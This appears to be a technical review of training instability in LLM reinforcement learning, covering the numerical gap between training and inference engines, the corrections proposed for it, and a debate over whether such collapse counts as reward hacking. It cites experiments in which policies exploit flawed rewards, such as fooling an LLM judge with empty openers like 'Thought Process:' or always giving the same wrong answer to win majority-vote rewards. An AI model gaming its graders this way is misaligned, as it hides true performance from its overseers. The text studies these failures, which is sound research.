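The gaps add up over an answer, because its log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. If the gap averages 0.001 over 8,000 tokens, the total is 8, and one engine gives the whole answer about 3,000 times the probability that the other does. Gaps with random signs partly cancel, so if their typical size is 0.01, the total over 8,000 tokens is usually around 0.9, a factor of about 2.4.

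Even a small gap between the training and inference engines' probabilities can bias an update, because the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero only over the policy's own samples. Suppose the training engine gives a rare token a probability of 10%, the inference engine gives it 15%, and every answer passing through this position has an advantage of −1. The average push on the rare token's logit should be zero, because the choice of token doesn't affect the advantage. But the token appears in 15% of samples instead of 10%, so the push is −0.05. Some gap remains after the inference engine loads the updated weights, so the next update pushes in the same direction.

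Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, trace the instability to this unwanted push, called *drift*. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, explain that drift moves the training engine's distribution towards the inference engine's where the expected advantage is positive, and away from it where the expected advantage is negative. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, but this doesn't prevent drift because it only makes advantages average zero over the answers to a prompt. The expected advantage is still negative after a mistake partway through an answer.

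### The VeXact comparison

VeXact is an inference engine whose log-probabilities match the training engine's bit for bit. It runs the same model code as the training engine, and its kernels add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, which makes it somewhat slower. The VeXact researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, on mathematics problems, once with vLLM and once with VeXact. They used REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm that makes one update per batch and has no clipping that might hide or distort the effect of the mismatch between inference and training.

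| Run | Training reward | Reward on AIME 2024 problems |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, before the decline at step 280 | 0.574 | 0.293 |
| vLLM, after the decline | 0.255 | 0.067 |
| VeXact | 0.753 | 0.534 |

A second model, Qwen3-1.7B, has no experts to route between. It too became unstable with vLLM and trained much more steadily with VeXact.

The two runs used the same reward function, and it is unlikely that only the collapsing run got far enough to find a loophole in it, since the stable run reached a higher reward. The collapsing run's measured reward also fell, whereas exploiting a loophole should keep it high. Numerical differences can therefore be enough to make an otherwise stable run collapse, even with the same reward function.

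Some collapses may have causes other than numerics. Dymetman's small policies lost their variety under exact gradients, with no second engine. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, the form and placement of the KL penalty determined whether training collapsed. The VeXact experiments also cover only mathematics, and the REINFORCE comparisons used one random seed.

### Two ways to fail under GRPO

GRPO needs the old policy's probability for its importance ratio, and either engine can supply it. With *recomputation*, the training engine scores the finished answers again before the first update. With *bypass*, the software reuses the probabilities that the inference engine recorded. The ratios are

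$$\rho_{\text{recomp}}=\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi^{\text{train}}_{\text{old}}},\qquad \rho_{\text{bypass}}=\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi^{\text{infer}}_{\text{old}}}.$$

The VeXact paper tests both recomputation and bypass with Qwen3-1.7B, again on mathematics. With VeXact, the training reward stayed near 0.93. With vLLM and recomputation, it fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 in the first 650 steps, partly recovered, then dropped again from about step 1,610 and was close to zero by step 1,665. With bypass, it fell only to roughly 0.4. Runs with two more random seeds, a Llama model and a different set of problems also favoured VeXact.

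The KL estimates gave no early warning under recomputation. The $k_1$ and $k_3$ estimates of the current policy's divergence from the old policy both stayed near the VeXact baseline for about 700 steps while the reward was already falling. This is probably because recomputation compares the training engine with itself, so the estimates leave out the gap between engines. Under bypass, which compares the two engines, both estimates rose noticeably. Divergence from the reference model is a different quantity and might have behaved differently.

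Recomputation fails because it treats the answers as if the training engine had generated them. If the inference engine gives a token a probability of 20% and the training engine gives it 10%, the token appears twice as often as it would if the training engine were sampling, so it needs half the usual weight. Recomputation starts its ratio at 1, which gives it full weight.

To see the effect on training, the researchers tracked $-(\rho-1)\hat A$, the part of a token's loss that changes with the ratio. With VeXact, this quantity is the same whichever engine supplies the old probability. With vLLM and recomputation, it shifted more for tokens with negative advantages than for tokens with positive ones. An error that depends on the sign of the advantage is more dangerous than random noise because it can build up from one update to the next.

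Bypass uses the right denominator, but the update still follows the gradient of the training engine's probabilities. The researchers argue that some of these updates exploit quirks of the training engine's arithmetic and don't improve the answers that the inference engine generates. To test this, they rescored earlier answers after each of the first ten updates on GSM8K. For 17.3% of tokens, the log-probability had moved in the opposite direction to the token's advantage, compared with none under VeXact.

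The 17.3% figure is hard to interpret. Because tokens share weights, an update can move a token's probability against its advantage even in exact arithmetic, so it is surprising that VeXact produced no such cases. Rounding could also account for much of the figure. If a token's log-probability hardly changes, rounding error determines the sign of the measured change, which will be wrong about half the time. Rounding would explain the whole figure if about 35% of tokens changed this little, and errors on such tokens might do little harm. The reward curves are much better evidence that the mismatch matters.

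### Changing the number format

In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) reduced the mismatch by switching from BF16 to FP16, without a new engine. FP16 is eight times more precise than BF16 but covers a much narrower range of numbers, so the main risk is that very small gradients round to zero. Training software avoids this by multiplying the loss by a large number before computing gradients, then dividing the gradients by the same number. Over whole answers, the mismatch was about 24 times smaller with FP16 than with BF16.

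One experiment compared BF16 and FP16 on 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved between 20% and 80% of the time before training. A sound algorithm should be able to bring accuracy on these problems close to 100%. With BF16, GRPO peaked at 73% in one training framework and 84% in another, then collapsed. With FP16, training stayed stable and accuracy approached 100%. A different model, OctoThinker-3B, became unstable after about 150 steps with BF16 but trained smoothly with FP16.

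Switching both engines to FP16 also makes the training engine's own calculations more precise, which might have helped regardless of the gap. Qi and colleagues separated these effects by keeping the training engine in BF16 and changing only the precision of the inference engine. Training lasted longer with more precise inference, and with 32-bit inference it didn't collapse at all. Since the training engine's rounding hadn't changed, the gap must have contributed to the collapse. More precise inference probably didn't help by producing better answers, because an untrained model scored about the same in all three formats. But 32-bit inference takes nearly three times as long to generate text, which makes it too slow for most purposes.

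FP16 does not help in every setup, so Qi and colleagues overgeneralize when they call floating-point precision the root cause of the mismatch and say that FP16 virtually eliminates it. In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with FP16 and saw much the same collapse as with BF16. Yu and colleagues tried FP16 on a mixture-of-experts model and got an average accuracy of 31.0%, the same as with no correction. FP16 makes rounding errors smaller, but even a tiny error can change the router's choice when two experts are almost tied.

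### Why the gap can grow during training

The gap seems to depend on more than software and number formats, since it can grow during a run while those stay the same. In Zhang and colleagues' BF16 run with Qwen3-4B-Base, it rose sharply at about step 300, just as accuracy on held-out problems collapsed. Qi and colleagues also saw the gap grow before their runs collapsed. For some tokens, one engine's probability ended up near 1 and the other's near 0, even though both engines had the same weights.

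Zhang and colleagues lowered the learning rate from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-7}$, which kept the gap small, and the run no longer collapsed as before. They suspect that large, noisy updates move the weights into regions where rounding errors have larger effects, which further degrades the updates. They haven't tested this explanation directly, but the result fits well with the VeXact comparison, where removing the gap prevented collapse at an unchanged learning rate. Collapse in these runs seems to have required both a gap and sufficiently large updates, since smaller updates prevented it even with a gap still present. However, the two experiments used different models and algorithms.

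Longer answers also make the gap grow. Zhang and colleagues define their measure as a sum over the tokens in an answer, so it rises with length even if the gap per token stays the same. Around step 100 in their runs, average length jumped from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000. The gap rose sharply about 200 steps later, so length can't be the whole explanation.

They also prove a limit on how far mismatch can distort the gradient. If the engines' next-token distributions differ by at most $\Delta$ in total variation, a measure of distance between distributions, and each token's gradient has length at most $B$, then for answers of $T$ tokens with rewards of 0 or 1,

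$$\|\nabla J_{\text{actual}}-\nabla J\|\le 2B\Delta T^2.$$

The square arises because a difference at one token also affects the text that follows. The difference in the text written by position $t$ can grow in proportion to $t$, and summing over all $T$ positions gives a total proportional to $T^2$. Tripling the length therefore raises the limit ninefold, though the actual error may be far below it.

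To prevent collapse, Zhang and colleagues start at the full learning rate and halve it at regular intervals until it reaches a tenth of its initial value. For the 4-billion-parameter model, where response length jumped near step 110, intervals of 125 and 204 steps prevented collapse, while 250 only delayed it. An 8-billion-parameter model, where length jumped near step 90, did best with an interval of 160. They recommend an interval of about 1.8 times the step at which length jumps. This figure comes from two models in one family, so it is a starting point for tuning rather than a reliable constant. The schedule also stabilised their FP16 run.

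Li and colleagues reached a different conclusion about growth, namely that the numerical gap stays roughly constant. They separate it from *policy lag*, which occurs when the inference engine generates text with older weights than the training engine is using. To do this, they have the training engine score each token a second time with the older weights $\theta_{\text{old}}$:

$$\delta_t=\underbrace{\log\pi^{\text{train}}_{\theta}-\log\pi^{\text{train}}_{\theta_{\text{old}}}}_{\text{policy lag}}+\underbrace{\log\pi^{\text{train}}_{\theta_{\text{old}}}-\log\pi^{\text{infer}}_{\theta_{\text{old}}}}_{\text{numerical gap}}.$$

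In Li and colleagues' runs, the lag grew during training but the numerical gap barely changed. Zhang and colleagues did see the gap grow, but lag can't explain that, because their runs made a single update per batch from fresh answers. The length of the runs is a better explanation for the disagreement. Li and colleagues trained for only 40 steps, deliberately stopping before any collapse, so their result doesn't rule out the gap growing hundreds of steps later.

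### Importance sampling and its successors

Engineers who keep two different engines can correct the updates instead. Importance sampling multiplies each token's update by

$$k_t=\frac{\pi_{\text{train}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{infer}}(a_t\mid s_t)}=e^{\delta_t}.$$

In the earlier example, the rare token gets a weight of $0.10/0.15=0.67$ and the common one $0.90/0.85=1.06$. The average push on the rare token's logit is then exactly zero, as it should be.

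However, a few tokens can receive very large weights. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes *truncated importance sampling* (TIS), which caps the weight at a constant $C$, often 2. This introduces some bias whenever the cap takes effect. TIS also corrects the ratio used in recomputation, because multiplying $\rho_{\text{recomp}}$ by $k_t$ gives $\rho_{\text{bypass}}$, whose denominator comes from the engine that generated the answer.

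Yu and colleagues measured how often very large disagreements occur. They used the difference between the two engines' log-odds for a token,

$$\varepsilon_t=\log\frac{p_t\,(1-q_t)}{q_t\,(1-p_t)},$$

where $p_t$ is the training engine's probability and $q_t$ the inference engine's. Among about 12 million tokens from each of two models, this difference was larger than 1 for 0.028% of tokens in an ordinary model and 1.13% in a mixture-of-experts model. The largest values were 2.1 and 19.4.

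Routing explains part of this heavy tail. In the mixture-of-experts model, the differences between the engines' log-probabilities had a standard deviation of 0.46 where the engines chose different experts in at least seven layers, and 0.24 where they chose the same experts in every layer. The standard deviation for the ordinary model was 0.08, so some of the excess remained even when the routing matched, perhaps because the engines had routed earlier tokens in the answer differently.

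Extreme tokens can make an exact correction very noisy. After reinforcement learning, the average of $e^{\varepsilon_t}$ in the mixture-of-experts model was 7, but the average of its square was 9.2 million. The effect on the weights is smaller, because

$$k_t=p_t+(1-p_t)e^{\varepsilon_t},$$

so a disagreement hardly changes the weight of a token that the training engine considers almost certain. Even so, Yu and colleagues' upper bound on the gradient's error was more than 20 times as high with exact weights as the corresponding bound without correction.

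The formula also shows a weakness of TIS, which is that a fixed cap allows much larger disagreements on likely tokens than on unlikely ones. Yu and colleagues' alternative, *calibrated importance sampling* (CIS), uses the cap $1+\lambda(1-p_t)$, which tightens as the token becomes more likely. The table applies both caps to two sizes of disagreement, with their choice of $\lambda=2.3$.

| Training engine's probability | Exact weight, $\varepsilon=1$ | Exact weight, $\varepsilon=2$ | TIS cap | CIS cap |
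|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.55 | 6.75 | 2 | 3.07 |
| 50% | 1.86 | 4.19 | 2 | 2.15 |
| 99% | 1.02 | 1.06 | 2 | 1.02 |

CIS reduces the token's weight under the larger disagreement, whatever the token's probability, and leaves it unchanged under the smaller one. TIS reduces the weight of the unlikely token in both cases and leaves the weight of the nearly certain token unchanged.

Yu and colleagues trained two Qwen mixture-of-experts models on GSM8K and averaged their accuracy over five mathematics tests. In the table below, IcePop excludes tokens whose weights fall outside a fixed range, and sequence masking excludes whole answers whose combined weight is too high.

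| Correction | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% ± 0.2 | 68.3% ± 0.3 |
| Exact weights | 32.5% ± 1.2 | 68.7% ± 0.3 |
| TIS | 31.4% ± 2.5 | 69.1% ± 0.3 |
| IcePop | 34.2% ± 0.6 | 69.0% ± 0.5 |
| Sequence masking | 31.2% ± 0.7 | 68.7% ± 0.2 |
| CIS | 34.8% ± 0.3 | 69.9% ± 0.6 |

The figures after ± are standard deviations over three seeds. CIS scored highest on both models and on a third, but it led IcePop by only 0.6 points on the smaller model. The uncorrected runs also finished above the untrained models, which scored 28.9% and 67.8%. These results are therefore better evidence about final accuracy than about preventing collapse.

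Evidence on collapse is less consistent, especially on whether to correct single tokens or whole answers. Li and Liu (2025) describe a trade-off between bias and variance. Token-level weights ignore differences in the preceding text, so they leave a bias that can grow with the square of the answer's length. Weights for whole answers remove that bias, but their variance can grow like $(1+\chi^2)^T$, where $\chi^2$ measures the mismatch per token and $T$ is the number of tokens. At $\chi^2=0.001$, this is 2.7 for 1,000 tokens and about 3,000 for 8,000 tokens.

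In Qi and colleagues' BF16 runs, GRPO with token-level TIS peaked at 82% and 88% in the two frameworks and then collapsed. Masking whole answers kept training stable but slow, and reached only 95%, compared with 99% with FP16. Zhang and colleagues found the reverse, with token-level TIS the only importance-sampling method they tried that prevented collapse. Most of the others eventually failed more completely than the uncorrected run. The two groups used different models, answer lengths and numbers of updates per batch, so neither ranking is likely to hold everywhere.

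The VeXact researchers compared corrections against a run with no mismatch. Under GRPO with Qwen3-1.7B, token-level TIS came close to that run when they also rejected answers with a large total gap between the engines. Rejecting answers according to how far the policy had moved since generating them worked less well, because that measure mixes the numerical gap with ordinary learning. These results are good evidence that reweighting can repair most of the damage, at least for one small model on mathematics. But rejected answers may contain useful information, and without a matching engine it's hard to know whether the thresholds are right.

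Even a perfect correction leaves what Qi and colleagues call the *deployment gap*. Training improves the policy's answers under the training engine's probabilities, but users receive answers from the inference engine.

Marek and Ryabinin's method, *score centering*, removes the drift without importance weights. At each position, it subtracts the gradient of the log-probability averaged over the inference engine's distribution. In the two-token example, this average is 0.05 for the rare token's logit, and subtracting it reduces the unwanted push to zero.

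Li and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-0.6B on Countdown, a game in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. In one condition the inference engine used 8-bit numbers, and in the other it kept the weights from the start of training. Accuracy started at 8.2%, and the table shows accuracy after 40 steps.

| Correction | 8-bit engine | Outdated weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
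| TIS | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| TIS and score centering | 46.0% | 32.0% |

With a 16-bit inference engine and current weights, accuracy reached 46.5%. Changing only the engine's precision to 8-bit lowered the uncorrected policy's accuracy by 20 points. Score centering recovered the whole loss, but it did much worse with outdated weights, where each update widens the lag and the remaining bias feeds into the next update. Li and colleagues' own method treats the numerical gap and the lag separately. It centers the gap, clips the lag, and refreshes the inference engine's weights when the lag grows too large. With outdated weights it reached 31.7%, about the same as TIS combined with score centering.

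## The argument that instability is itself a kind of hacking

In *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026) treat a collapse caused by rounding errors as a kind of hacking, even when the reward is sound and nobody has gamed it. Rounding errors and clipping change how much each token counts in an update, so the optimiser maximises something slightly different from what the developer intended. They call this *objective-level hacking*.

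### The extra term in the objective

Let $X_{i,t}$ be what token $t$ of answer $i$ contributes to the GRPO objective. This is its importance ratio times its advantage, divided by the number of answers in the group and the length of the answer. Without clipping or a KL penalty, the intended objective is

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\Big[\sum_{i,t}X_{i,t}(\theta)\Big],$$

where the average is over answers that the training engine would write. In practice the inference engine writes them, so each token turns up too often or too rarely by a factor of $w_{i,t}=\pi_{\text{infer}}/\pi_{\text{train}}$, with both probabilities taken from the old policy. The actual objective is therefore

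$$J'(\theta)\approx\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\Big[\sum_{i,t}w_{i,t}X_{i,t}(\theta)\Big].$$

At every position $w$ averages 1 over the training engine's distribution, because the inference engine's probabilities sum to one. Subtracting $J$ then leaves a covariance:

$$\Delta J=J'-J\approx\sum_{i,t}\operatorname{Cov}_{\text{train}}\big(X_{i,t},\,w_{i,t}\big).$$

The extra term is large when the tokens that the inference engine over-samples also contribute most to the objective. Training can therefore raise $J'$ by improving the answers or by strengthening this correlation.

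Take the earlier example of a rare token with a probability of 10% in the training engine and 15% in the inference engine, where every answer has an advantage of −1. The weight $w$ is 1.5 for the rare token and 0.944 for the common one. Let $p$ be the current policy's probability for the rare token. Leaving out the group size and length, $J$ is −1 whatever $p$ is, but

$$J'=-\big(1.5\,p+0.944\,(1-p)\big),\qquad \Delta J\approx0.056-0.556\,p.$$

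The extra term is zero at $p=0.1$ and rises to 0.056 as $p$ falls to zero, so suppressing the rare token raises the optimiser's objective without making any answer better. The term's slope with respect to the token's logit is −0.05, which is the unwanted push from the previous section.

The derivation establishes a bias but doesn't explain why the gap between the engines should grow. Where the advantage is positive, the bias alone would narrow the gap. Dong and colleagues hypothesize that a persistent bias drives the weights into regions where the gap is larger, but this needs experimental testing. The formula also corrects each token only for its own probability and ignores differences in the text before it.

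Clipping can be written in the same form. If $\phi_{i,t}$ is 0 for a clipped token and 1 for any other, clipping adds $\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[\sum X_{i,t}(\phi_{i,t}-1)]$ to the objective. Developers clip on purpose, so the claim is only that clipping has a side effect they didn't intend.

### Testing the extra term

The main experiments trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on mathematics problems with no KL penalty. Each step used 16 answers to each of 128 problems and made four updates. Dong and colleagues measured mismatch as the standard deviation of $\pi_{\text{train}}/\pi_{\text{infer}}$ over all tokens in a step.

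They first added truncated importance sampling (TIS) to ordinary GRPO. TIS changes how samples are weighted in the update but doesn't change either engine's arithmetic, so it can only affect the growth of mismatch through the updates. With TIS, mismatch grew much more slowly, entropy fell more slowly, and validation accuracy was higher. Mismatch still grew, though, which may mean it has other causes.

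Next they kept the lower clipping limit at 0.2 and set the upper one to 0.2, 0.24 or 0.28. Mismatch grew fastest with the tightest upper limit. At step 400 that run was clipping about 0.35% of tokens, compared with 0.13% in the run with the loosest limit. The faster growth under the tightest limit counts against the idea that large updates alone drive it, since a looser limit allows larger updates. But the upper limit also affects entropy, as Park and colleagues showed, so the token weights may not be the only thing that changed.

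Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), which clips whole answers instead of single tokens, showed no such growth. It clipped far more, about 15% at step 4 and 8.5% at step 400, so the amount of clipping can't explain the growth. Dong and colleagues argue that token-level clipping causes it by changing the relative weights of tokens. But GSPO also replaces the token-level importance ratio with one for the whole answer, so this comparison changes two things at once.

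The most informative experiments started from the stable GSPO setup and deliberately distorted the token weights. Most of them multiplied the contribution of every token with a probability below 10% by a constant $\delta$.

| Change to the token weights | Growth of mismatch |
|---|---|
| None | No abnormal growth |
| Rare tokens multiplied by 1.2, 2 or 3 | Abnormal growth, faster with a larger $\delta$ |
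| Rare tokens multiplied by 0 | Abnormal growth |
| Every token multiplied by random noise with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.2 | No abnormal growth |

Removing rare tokens from the update had the same kind of effect as emphasising them, so a larger total update can't be the explanation. Random noise and $\delta=1.2$ both change a token's weight by about 20%, but only the systematic change, $\delta=1.2$, made mismatch grow. Dong and colleagues report only one noise level, so stronger random noise might still do the same.

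### What is still only a correlation

Dong and colleagues promise a "causal account" in their abstract, but in their list of contributions they claim only that the distortions are "statistically correlated" with growing mismatch. The injections support a stronger claim than correlation. The researchers chose the distortions themselves, so growing mismatch can't have caused them, and in this model distorted weights evidently do make mismatch grow.

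It is less certain that the distortions in an ordinary run have the same effect. The TIS and clipping experiments suggest that they do, but each changes more than one property of training. It is also unclear how much of the damage occurs through mismatch. In the runs that over-weighted rare tokens, performance declined irreversibly and entropy rose. A policy that writes more rare tokens will show more mismatch anyway, because the engines differ most on those tokens. However, mismatch was already rising visibly in these runs while entropy and the gradient norm still looked normal.

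Repeating the injections with VeXact, which eliminates the mismatch, would settle whether growing mismatch is the reason accuracy fell. VeXact's GRPO runs stayed stable, which hints that clipping does harm only when there is mismatch, but those runs used a much smaller model without mixture-of-experts layers.

Dong and colleagues explain the irreversibility by a feedback loop in which mismatch distorts the weights, which increases the mismatch. Their evidence is that the average of $\pi_{\text{train}}/\pi_{\text{infer}}$ among rare tokens kept falling during training. They attribute this to "survival bias", meaning that a rare token enters the data only if the inference engine samples it, so that engine tends to overestimate its probability. But their proof concerns the inverse ratio. At any position, the average of $\pi_{\text{train}}/\pi_{\text{infer}}$ over the inference engine's samples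 is exactly 1, so survival bias alone can't lower it. A more likely cause is that they grouped tokens by the training engine's probability, which puts tokens whose probability that engine underestimates into the rare group.

Li and colleagues dispute the loop itself. They found one only in policy lag, while the numerical gap barely changed, though their runs were short and used small dense models. In Dong and colleagues' own results, mismatch likewise barely rose in a dense 7-billion-parameter model, from 0.0106 to 0.0108, but it rose from 0.0142 to 0.0266 in a mixture-of-experts model over the same number of gradient steps. Rapid growth may therefore depend partly on expert routing, although the two models also differed in size, starting point and training data.

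Zhang and colleagues did see the gap grow without experts, and prevented collapse by lowering the learning rate. A lower learning rate shrinks the effects of both bias and random noise, so their result is as consistent with a feedback loop driven by bias as with their own explanation, which emphasises noisy gradients.

### How far the analogy with reward hacking holds

In both failures, training optimises a computed quantity that no longer matches the intended one. A systematic error matters more than a random one of similar size, because it can push training in the same direction step after step. Dong and colleagues also have some evidence that the unintended quantity rises. In their run with $\delta=2$, the total advantage of the rare tokens, which they tracked as a stand-in for $\Delta J$, grew abnormally. This is the nearest equivalent to a rising proxy reward, although the total can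 also grow because the policy produces more rare tokens.

The gap is in a different place. A flawed reward gives a bad answer a high score, but here the score is right and the fault enters when the software converts it into an update. An engineer watching the reward would also see something different. Gao and colleagues' policies earned more proxy reward as their quality fell, whereas the collapsing run in the VeXact comparison lost reward while the optimiser improved a quantity that nobody was plotting.

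Reward hacking also usually produces a strategy that a reader can describe, such as copying whole sentences from the source. The equivalent here would be "use more of the tokens that the inference engine overrates when the advantage is positive". No reader could recognise that in an answer, and Dong and colleagues' evidence is training curves and token probabilities. The negative KL estimates described earlier are a borderline case, because a policy could learn to produce them.

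A more accurate reward wouldn't help, since the distorted weights multiply whatever advantage the reward produces. Shifting the reward can help, though. Marek and Ryabinin, in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-1.7B on Countdown after slightly perturbing the inference engine's weights. Training was least stable with rewards of 1 and 0, and most stable when they subtracted the group's average, which doesn't change how the answers rank.

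### Does the wider definition exclude anything?

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls two reward functions *hackable* if some change of policy raises the expected reward under one and lowers it under the other. Suppose a household robot should clean three equally important rooms, but its proxy reward counts only the attic. Cleaning just the attic then gives a higher proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms, but a lower true reward.

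Under Skalse and colleagues' definition, a constant reward can't be hacked, because all policies score the same. But Marek and Ryabinin point out that a constant reward of +1 still moves the policy when the engines disagree. Objective-level hacking therefore includes cases that this definition rules out.

The distortion doesn't fit their definition, even if one treats $w$ times the reward as a second reward function. In the two-token example, let the common token earn 1 and the rare one 0.9. Multiplying by $w$ gives 0.94 and 1.35, which reverses the ranking and makes the pair of reward functions hackable. But if the software first subtracts the average reward of 0.99, the products are about +0.01 and −0.14, and the correct ranking returns. Subtracting a constant doesn't change what the developer wants, so the apparent hack came from how the update was calculated. The weights also change at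 every step, so there is no fixed second reward to compare with the first.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking relative to a base policy. A proxy must correlate with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour, and reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for that proxy earns less true reward than the base policy does. The first condition excludes training on the exact opposite of the true reward. The second is ambiguous because "optimised for" could just mean "trained on", or it could also require the policy to score well on the proxy. When Li and colleagues trained with outdated weights and no correction, accuracy fell almost to zero under a reward for correct answers. That would be reward hacking if "optimised for" just meant "trained on", even though the proxy and the true reward agree. But the definition seems to require a good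 proxy score, which would exclude this case, since Laidlaw and colleagues call a proxy hackable only when a policy that is optimal for it does worse than the base policy.

Recent surveys mostly support the narrower reading. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes reward hacking as improving a measured objective by exploiting omissions or artifacts. A collapsing run doesn't fit this description because its measured objective gets worse, even though a rounding error is an artifact. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) sorts hacks by where the exploitation happens, including surface features of the answer, the evaluator, and the environment of tools and tests. A distorted token weight doesn't fit any of these three categories.

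An altered objective isn't enough to show hacking, because ordinary GRPO already has one. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) shows that dividing by the standard deviation makes idealised GRPO maximise the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ over questions, where $p$ is the chance of a correct answer. Raising $p$ from 95% to 100% adds 0.45 to a question's term in this average, while raising it from 50% to 60% adds only 0.20, although the second change improves average accuracy twice as much. A policy that answers every question correctly still maximises both this objective and average accuracy. GRPO's token-weight distortions would not change this policy either, because every advantage would be zero. With a flawed reward model, by contrast, the policy that maximises the objective can be a bad one.

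Taken literally, the definition of objective-level hacking covers any change in token weights, because any such change can be written as an extra term $\Delta J$. This includes the cap in TIS and GSPO's clipping of whole answers, both of which made training steadier. The definition excludes failures caused by independent noise, which adds nothing to the objective on average. It also excludes the loss of variety in Dymetman's small policies, which followed the exact gradient of the intended objective.

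The term would be more useful if it applied only when the extra term rises during training while performance on the intended task falls. The run with $\delta=2$ comes closest to meeting this standard among those Dong and colleagues describe. They don't report the corresponding measurement for their ordinary GRPO runs, in which they didn't deliberately distort the weights.

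## Experiments with exploitable rewards

Dong and colleagues studied runs in which the reward was sound but the training software distorted the updates. The opposite experiment is to use ordinary training software with a reward that has a known flaw. If reward hacking causes instability, the training curves should become unstable when the policy starts exploiting the flaw.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* calls reward hacking a "structural instability" of training on proxies, but says it rarely looks like total task collapse. Clear exceptions involve an easily exploited model judge and policies that grade their own outputs.

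### A judge that accepts empty answers

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with REINFORCE on 30,000 questions. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, graded each answer pass or fail by comparing it with a reference answer. During training, the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and KL surged.

They then gave the trained policy 5,000 other questions. It answered 94% of them with only "Thought Process:", and nearly all its other answers were similar openers, such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge passed about 90% of these answers. The answers contained no solutions, so true accuracy must have been close to zero.

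The exploit alone can explain why this run looks like a collapse on the length and KL curves but a success on the reward curve. Suppose the base model had a one-in-a-million chance of writing "Thought Process:" and stopping. Raising that chance to 94% would produce a KL of about 13 nats per answer. That is 0.026 nats per token over 500 tokens, but more than 3 per token over four. If a KL plot averages over tokens, shorter answers therefore make the surge look much larger. The run's penalty coefficient was 0.01, so 13 nats would lower the reward by only 0.13, compared with the 1 given for a pass (ignoring reward normalisation).

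The answers also became much less varied. If the 5,000 answers were ordinary samples, their distribution had an entropy of only about 0.3 nats per answer, even when pooled across all questions.

The judge's weakness doesn't depend on this policy. The same judge accepted "Thought process:" as a correct answer to between 67% and 91% of questions in five test sets. Removing the question from the judge's prompt, leaving only the answer and the reference, cut this from 91% to zero on GSM8K, but only from 68% to 54% on a set of general reasoning questions. Zhao and colleagues also trained new judges on 20,000 opening sentences labelled as wrong, and these judges almost never accepted an opening sentence as an answer. Repeating the collapsed run with one of them would test directly whether the exploit caused the collapse.

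### Training on the policy's own majority vote

Some researchers train models without reference answers. They sample several answers to each problem, treat the most common final answer as correct, and reward every sample that agrees with it. This can work while the policy is usually right, but a policy that always gives the same wrong answer also receives the maximum reward.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a majority-vote reward on about 17,400 competition problems, with 32 answers per problem. A comparison run used correct labels. At first, held-out accuracy rose at a similar rate in both runs. In the majority-vote run, it peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while it kept rising in the run with correct labels. The majority-vote reward and KL both jumped just as accuracy fell.

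The runs were meant to differ only in their reward, so the flaw in the reward very probably caused the collapse. In the VeXact comparison, by contrast, the reward stayed the same and changing the inference engine prevented collapse.

After the collapse, the policy wrote a string of nearly random tokens followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. Random text has high token-level entropy, so an engineer watching for entropy collapse would have missed this exploit.

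Other policies learned the same kind of exploit while still writing sensible text. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) shows two responses from a Qwen2.5-3B policy after 846 steps of majority-vote training on science problems. The reasoning in each reaches the correct result, 68.4 grams in one and a formula in the other, but both final answers are 0. Both responses received the full reward because all the other samples also ended in 0.

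KL could stay low in such a run. If the base model had a one-in-a-million chance of ending a 300-token solution with 0, always doing so would add 13.8 nats per answer, or 0.046 per token. Replacing the whole solution with random text would add far more. The KL rise therefore depends on how much text the exploit changes, which can differ greatly between policies that hack the same reward.

It is unclear why Shafayat and colleagues' policy stopped producing sensible reasoning, since the reward depends only on the final answer. Once all 32 samples agree, every advantage is zero, and the remaining KL penalty should move the policy's text back towards the reference model's. The random text therefore probably became common before all the samples agreed. It may have made the policy's answers depend less on the problem, or it may have come from a separate instability.

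Rewards for confidence behave differently again. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, list several, including

$$r(x,y)=-\frac1{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}H\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big),$$

which is the negative of the answer's average token entropy. Under this reward, entropy collapse and high reward are the same event by construction. It is the clearest case of collapse being reward hacking, but only because the designer made low entropy the proxy for correctness.

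*Co-rewarding* (2025) compared a reward for low entropy with majority voting on mathematics problems. Both quickly reached their highest reward and collapsed. Answers became short and ended in a wrong 0 under majority voting, while under the entropy reward they grew longer, repeating a few tokens until the software cut them off. If the reward is an average over tokens, this repetition raises it. For example, adding 900 almost certain tokens to 100 tokens with an entropy of 0.3 nats each lowers the average entropy from 0.3 to 0.03 nats.

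### How one answer spreads to every problem

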